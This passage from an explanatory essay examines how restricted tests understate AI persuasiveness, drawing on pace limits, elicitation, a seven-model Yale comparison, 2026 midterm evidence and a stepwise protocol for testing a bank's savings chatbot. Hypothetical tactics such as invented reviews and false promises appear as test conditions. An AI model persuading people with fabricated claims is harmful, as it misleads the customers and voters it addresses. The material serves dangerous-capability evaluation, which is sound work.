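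| Could AI pass as an ordinary forum member? | No limit beyond ethics | Human pace | The operator's budget |
| What would AI add for a fraudster with £2,000? | No limit beyond ethics | No limit | £2,000 with AI and £2,000 without |
| What is the most this system could do? | No limit beyond ethics | No limit | No limit |

A tester with enough participants can answer two of these questions at once by randomly assigning some customers to the limited chatbot and others to the unlimited one. The difference between the groups is the effect of the limit. If the bank's chatbot sells 30 accounts per 100 customers without the limit and 24 with it, a test of only the limited chatbot would have missed six sales per 100 customers.

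## What a restricted test shows about more capable systems

The bank's limited chatbot sold 24 accounts per 100 customers. Without the limit it could have sold at least that many, because it could have kept using the same tactics at the same pace. A tester can therefore use a restricted test to show that an AI is persuasive, but will find it much harder to show with one that an AI isn't.

### Why a high score proves more than a low one

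A test may permit only some of the tactics an AI could use. Suppose accurate figures would move the savings chatbot's customers by 8 points, flattery by 5, invented reviews by 11 and a false promise of early withdrawals by 14. The best possible result is then 8 points if the test permits only figures and flattery, compared with 14 if it permits every tactic.

Best effect within S ≤ best effect within T

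The left side can't be larger than the right, because every tactic in S is also in T. The two sides are equal if the strongest tactic in T is also in S. A combination of tactics, such as figures followed by flattery, counts here as a tactic of its own.

The inequality holds only for the same AI, audience and outcome. A tester can't, for example, use it to infer an AI's effect on actions from its effect on opinions. A chatbot that barely changes customers' ratings of an account might still sell a lot of accounts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both what people thought of a petition and whether they signed it, and found sizable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

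A high score can also be partly luck. A tester who tries 20 sets of instructions on 50 people each, then reports the best one, will usually overstate its effect. Testing that set again on new people solves this.

A low score is reassuring only if the tactics left out of the test don't matter. They don't matter if nobody can use them in practice. For example, a bank can ignore phone calls if its software has no connection to the telephone network, though a fraudster running the same model on his own computer can add one. Omitted tactics also matter little if other tests have shown them to be weak. Personalisation added less than one point in the 2025 study of political issues, so a similar test without it would have missed little. But a tactic that is weak in one short chat may be stronger over a month or when combined with something else.

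Poor elicitation can hide ability even within S, as it did in the 2025 study when models had only a goal and no instruction to use information. Leaving chance aside, the full relationship is:

Measured effect ≤ best effect within S ≤ best effect within T

A company with a threshold for dangerous persuasion can therefore use a restricted test to show that a model has crossed it, but needs evidence about both gaps to show that a model hasn't.

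### What a test at human pace would have missed

The 2026 comparison with expert persuaders gives a rough estimate of one such gap. In its first two experiments, the AI at full speed moved people by an average of 13.9 points (about 13 if the third experiment is included). Limiting the AI to a debater's pace reduced its effect by 4.2 points.

Effect at human pace: 13.9 − 4.2 = 9.7 points

Share missed: 4.2 ÷ 13.9 = about 30%

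Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that could move people by 12 points. A tester who used only the slowed AI would have reported 9.7 points, and the company would have released the model without the safeguards, even though the same model moved people by more than 12 points at full speed.

The full-speed figure of 13.9 points also comes from a restricted test. The AI had one text chat with a stranger, and the researchers had told it to rely on information. A pace limit would have hidden 30% of that effect, but it could hide a greater share of the largest possible effect. If the largest possible effect were 20 points, the human-pace test would have missed just over half of it. Nobody has measured whether 20 points is realistic.

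### Why the trend can't forecast a stronger model

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the normal AI made about 37, which is 1.62 doublings. A forecast based on this gap may be unreliable.

4.2 points ÷ 1.62 doublings = about 2.6 points per doubling

For a more capable model that could make 74 claims, the formula predicts 16.5 points. The table continues from there, on the assumption that the AI still uses about 51 words per claim, as the normal AI did, and that people read 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading.

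| Claims per conversation | Predicted effect, in points | Words written by the AI | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (observed) | 13.9 | 1,900 | 8 minutes |
| 74 | 16.5 | 3,800 | 16 minutes |
| 148 | 19.1 | 7,600 | 32 minutes |
| 296 | 21.7 | 15,200 | 63 minutes |

The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so one doubling already gives people more text than they have time to read. A better writer might need fewer words per claim. The slowed AI used only about 29, and at that rate 1,900 words would hold around 65 claims. But people also have to understand and remember the claims, and at some point they will start to skim or close the window.

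The formula doesn't even fit the people in the same experiment. The coached debaters made 4 or 5 claims, for which it predicts about 6 points, but they achieved 9.7. The number of claims also wasn't randomly assigned, so making a model produce more of them might not have the predicted effect.

A stronger model might also persuade in a way that depends little on how many claims it makes. It could work out sooner which doubt is holding a customer back and answer only that one. It would then have a larger effect with fewer claims, but the formula would predict a smaller effect.

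A ceiling estimated within S can tell us little about T. For example, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) found that the leading models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for single written messages. It said the ceiling might be higher for models trained to persuade. Within two years, experiments with conversations had measured larger effects. These results don't refute the estimate, which didn't cover conversations.

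From the results of their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that models trained with 100 times as much computing power as the leading ones would gain 3.19 points. Two versions of GPT-4o in the same study differed by more than that, 3.5 points. So changes a developer makes after the initial training can matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, and they are much harder to predict from outside the company.

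### Seven models compared at Yale

Testing several models side by side gives better evidence about how persuasion varies with capability. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from 2025 in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, a Yale University study with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

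The August experiment (12,988 people) compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The November experiment (6,157 people) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and each chatbot argued against what the participant already believed. Half the chatbots in each experiment were simply told to persuade, and half were told to use the information strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study.

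The next table gives the November results. Each number is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with people who watched an unrelated video. These numbers aren't comparable with the 13.9 points above, which measure how far the average opinion moved.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information strategy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
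| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information strategy. A tester who used only the information strategy, the best instruction in the 2025 study, would have ranked GPT-5 last and missed 46% of its effect. A tester who used only the plain instruction would have underestimated Claude's effect by about 14%. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information strategy in August (12.7 against 17.1), so GPT-5's result probably isn't due to chance.

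This is an example of poor elicitation. The same problem may have affected the 2026 expert comparison, in which every model that argued about policy, including GPT-5.4, had instructions to provide information. If GPT-5.4 resembles GPT-5 in this respect, it could have done better with simpler instructions.

Refusals don't explain the differences. The models agreed to persuade in every August conversation, and Chen and colleagues mention only one refusal in November, by Claude.

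General ability doesn't explain the differences in persuasiveness well. Chen and colleagues mention that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, which is about double the score of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Yet Grok was the least persuasive of the four models in November. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok was 6 points with a standard error of about 2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 on the same issue could easily be due to chance.

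Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments can't show this directly, because participants and instructions changed between August and November. But Grok 4 was tested both times, so it can serve as a rough baseline. The table shows how far each company's model was ahead of Grok 4, calculated from the published effects.

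| Company | August model | Lead on immigration / wage | November model | Lead on immigration / wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% / 25% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% / 56% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% / 11% | Gemini 3 | 27% / 27% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 1% / −8% | GPT-5 | 32% / 36% |

All three companies' newer models did better relative to Grok 4 than their older models had. That fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion, although the uncertainty is large and Grok 4 may have been worse at arguing against people's existing views, which it had to do every time in November. Even if the gains are real, two generations are too few to establish a trend. The results are still a good reason for testers not to reuse last year's score for this year's model.

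The researchers also looked for tactics without starting from a fixed list. They gave sample conversations to GPT-5 mini, asked it what might explain the differences in persuasion, and merged the answers into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations on each strategy. Persuasion was most strongly linked to urging people to do something outside the chat, such as calling a state representative, and had almost no link to citing sources and numbers.

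That last result conflicts with the idea that more claims mean more persuasion, but neither finding is causal. For example, a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only once somebody has started to agree with it. The result does show that a pattern found in one set of models and issues can disappear in another, which is a serious problem for anyone applying such a pattern to a future model.

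### How experiments can overstate persuasion

Forbidden tactics and poor instructions can make a test's result too low, while the choice of participants can make it too high.

Participants in the 2026 expert comparison volunteered to hold a conversation and earned about £12 an hour for it. The AI beat human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups of these participants, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who wouldn't choose to have such conversations may respond differently. A customer who gets an unexpected message from a bank, for example, hasn't volunteered and isn't paid to read it.

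In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the essayist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) calls these conditions "easy-mode persuasion". Tadepalli adds that people willing to discuss a political issue with a stranger for money may not hold their views very strongly, and that the AI can write long, coherent paragraphs to someone who trusts it by default.

The result also depends on what participants know about the chatbot. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two American experiments in which some people read a warning before talking with a chatbot that tried to change their views. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by about 46%. If the savings chatbot moved unwarned customers by 10 points, the same reduction would leave an effect of 5.4 points.

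*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, run in the last week of July 2026. All participants used the same chatbot, but some saw a card that quoted its instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion. This result matters more for a bank or a political party that obeys the law, because few fraudsters will disclose their chatbot's instructions.

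These problems don't cancel out the effect of the missing tactics. A pace limit might hide 30% of an effect, while moving from paid volunteers to strangers with phones can remove nearly all of it, and both figures vary by threat model. A high score from a restricted test is still a lower limit on how much the AI can influence attentive volunteers, but not on how much it will influence the public.

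### Whether missing evidence shows a missing effect

Three writers argued in 2026 that AI's success at persuasion in experiments hasn't turned into visible influence. Simon blames a series of bottlenecks, above all the difficulty of getting people's attention and then changing their existing views. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks experiments may understate what the latest models can do, but gives more weight to how little effect those models seem to have had outside the laboratory. Tadepalli goes furthest, arguing that persuasion in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world.

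Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had worked, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

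This argument is a weak test of the experiments, which measured conversations rather than advertisements made with AI. We also don't know how Republicans would have done without the ads. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, such as who answers them, and the last polls would already include any voters the ads had persuaded by then.

Text-message campaigns are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with his chatbot. Suppose each of those conversations had worked as well as the conversations with the full-speed AI in the 2026 experiments.

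1.7% × 13.9 points = about 0.24 points per person texted

If the chatbot moved people by only 2 points, the average would be 0.03 points. No election result or ordinary poll could distinguish 0.24 from 0.03, or either from zero. To detect a 0.24-point effect by comparing people who received a text with people who didn't, a researcher would need roughly 170,000 people in each group, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

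Counting the voters who changed their minds supports the same conclusion. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the 2025 election experiments, told AFP that about one in 25 participants in the United States, and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland, changed whom they said they would vote for. At those rates, Parsi's 400 conversations would have changed the voting intentions of between 16 and 40 people. Rand cautioned in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

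Other campaigns reached more people, but the rates are similar. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told KERA News (*Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026) that 5% to 10% of people respond to texts. His firm had sent two and a half million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%, so most responses presumably didn't become conversations. He said that 10% to 20% of the people who responded sent or received ten or more texts, and he told CBS News that the same share of people who reply stay for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes the figure for hour-long conversations to the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, but it describes Santalucia's experience, not Parsi's.

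The low response rates do support Simon, because they show that this way of reaching voters drew few of them into a conversation. A campaign manager would be right to care more about that than about the 13.9 points. But the low rates don't show that the conversations failed to persuade the people who had them.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on such operations, from 2024, covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely they had spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that a motivated government can have a capable chatbot and still fail to find an audience, but weaker evidence about the best operations, because OpenAI can report only those it catches and the models used are now more than two years old.

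He also doubts that anonymous accounts posting in support of Nvidia's sales to China have changed any minds. He may be right, but people are bad at recognizing what has persuaded them. Someone who has read 50 such posts and become slightly more relaxed about exports is unlikely to remember which post caused the change.

How much we can learn from the missing evidence depends on what we expected to see. If AI had held long, persuasive conversations with tens of millions of voters, somebody would probably have noticed, so the lack of evidence is itself strong evidence that this didn't happen. If AI held persuasive conversations with only a few thousand people per campaign, we'd expect to see nothing, just as we would if the conversations had no effect, so the midterms are almost no evidence about persuasion at that scale.

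Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Linch defines persuasion broadly, so an AI that nobody replies to counts as a mediocre persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues measure what happens once a conversation has begun. An AI could be better than a professional at persuading people in a conversation but worse at starting one, so a tester should report those two results separately.

A campaign could learn more by assigning people at random only after they reply. It could text all 23,000 voters in the same way, then give half of the 400 who reply a persuasive chatbot and the other half a neutral one. If all 400 rated the candidate before and after, 200 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of about 4 points. The campaign would learn how persuasive the chatbot is with people who chose to reply, and could use the 1.7% reply rate to judge how much that matters.

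### Relaxing one restriction at a time

To learn what a restricted result leaves out, a tester can start with the narrowest test and remove one limit at each step. The table shows these steps for the savings chatbot, using an invented account so that false statements do no lasting harm. Limits removed in earlier steps stay removed, except in the last step.

| Step | What changes | Conclusion if the effect rises | Conclusion if it doesn't |
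|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point: true statements, a simple goal, human pace, one text chat, paid participants | The chatbot can persuade attentive people at a person's pace | These instructions don't work under these limits |
| 2 | The tester searches for the best instructions | The simple goal hid some ability | This search found nothing better, though another might |
| 3 | No limit on length or speed | A human-pace test understates this model by the measured amount | A pace limit costs this model little in one chat |
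| 4 | False and misleading statements allowed | An honesty-only test understates the risk from a dishonest user | Lying adds little for this account, but it might for a fraudulent scheme |
| 5 | Training on which chats worked | Someone able to train the model could make it more persuasive | This amount of training didn't help |
| 6 | A month of contact | A single chat misses what builds up over time | A month adds little with these participants |
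| 7 | Voice calls as well as text | A text-only test understates what the model can do | This voice system adds little |
| 8 | Unpaid customers, a real account, true statements only | The bank can persuade people who choose to reply better than it could persuade volunteers | Compare the size with step 3 to see how much payment and attention mattered |

At each step, the tester needs a neutral chat for comparison, in the same format and lasting the same length of time. For example, the tester should compare a month of sales messages with a month of messages about cooking.

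The last step returns to true statements because nobody should lie to real customers about their savings. It therefore can't show how well a lying chatbot would do in ordinary life. As suggested for the campaign, the tester should invite everyone in the same way, then randomly assign those who accept. The tester can then report the effect on people who chat and the average effect across everyone invited, counting those who ignored the invitation as unaffected.

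A result that "doesn't rise" has to mean more than a result that isn't statistically significant. Suppose a difference of 2 points would matter to the bank, and that ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points once the tester has accounted for people's first rating. The number of people for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is roughly:

16 × (15 ÷ 2)² = 900 in each group

With groups of this size, the margin of error on a difference is about 1.4 points. If lifting the pace limit raises the effect by an estimated 0.3 points, the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.7, and the tester can say that the limit reduces the effect by less than 2 points. If the estimate is 1.0, the interval reaches 2.4, and the tester can't rule out a reduction of 2 points or more. Eight groups need 7,200 people. Adding a neutral group of the same size at each step would bring the total to 14,400, about twice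 as many as took part in the 2026 expert comparison.

The order of the steps can change the results. Suppose the chatbot scores 6 points with a simple goal at human pace, 7 with a simple goal at full speed, 8 with the best instructions at human pace, and 12 with the best instructions at full speed. Lifting the pace limit adds 1 point before the search for better instructions and 4 points after it. A tester who tried full speed first might conclude that pace hardly matters and never test it again. Testers should therefore repeat the search for instructions whenever a later step gives the model something new to work with.

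It makes sense to test a newer model first with the widest range of tactics that an ethics committee will accept. If a well-elicited model has little effect with many tactics allowed, the inequality implies that it would also have little effect with fewer, so the tester can skip the narrower tests for that audience and outcome. The tester first has to check that the model tried to persuade, since a refusal would also produce a low score. If the effect is large, the tester can restore the limits one at a time to see which would make the bank's chatbot safer and how much each would reduce sales.
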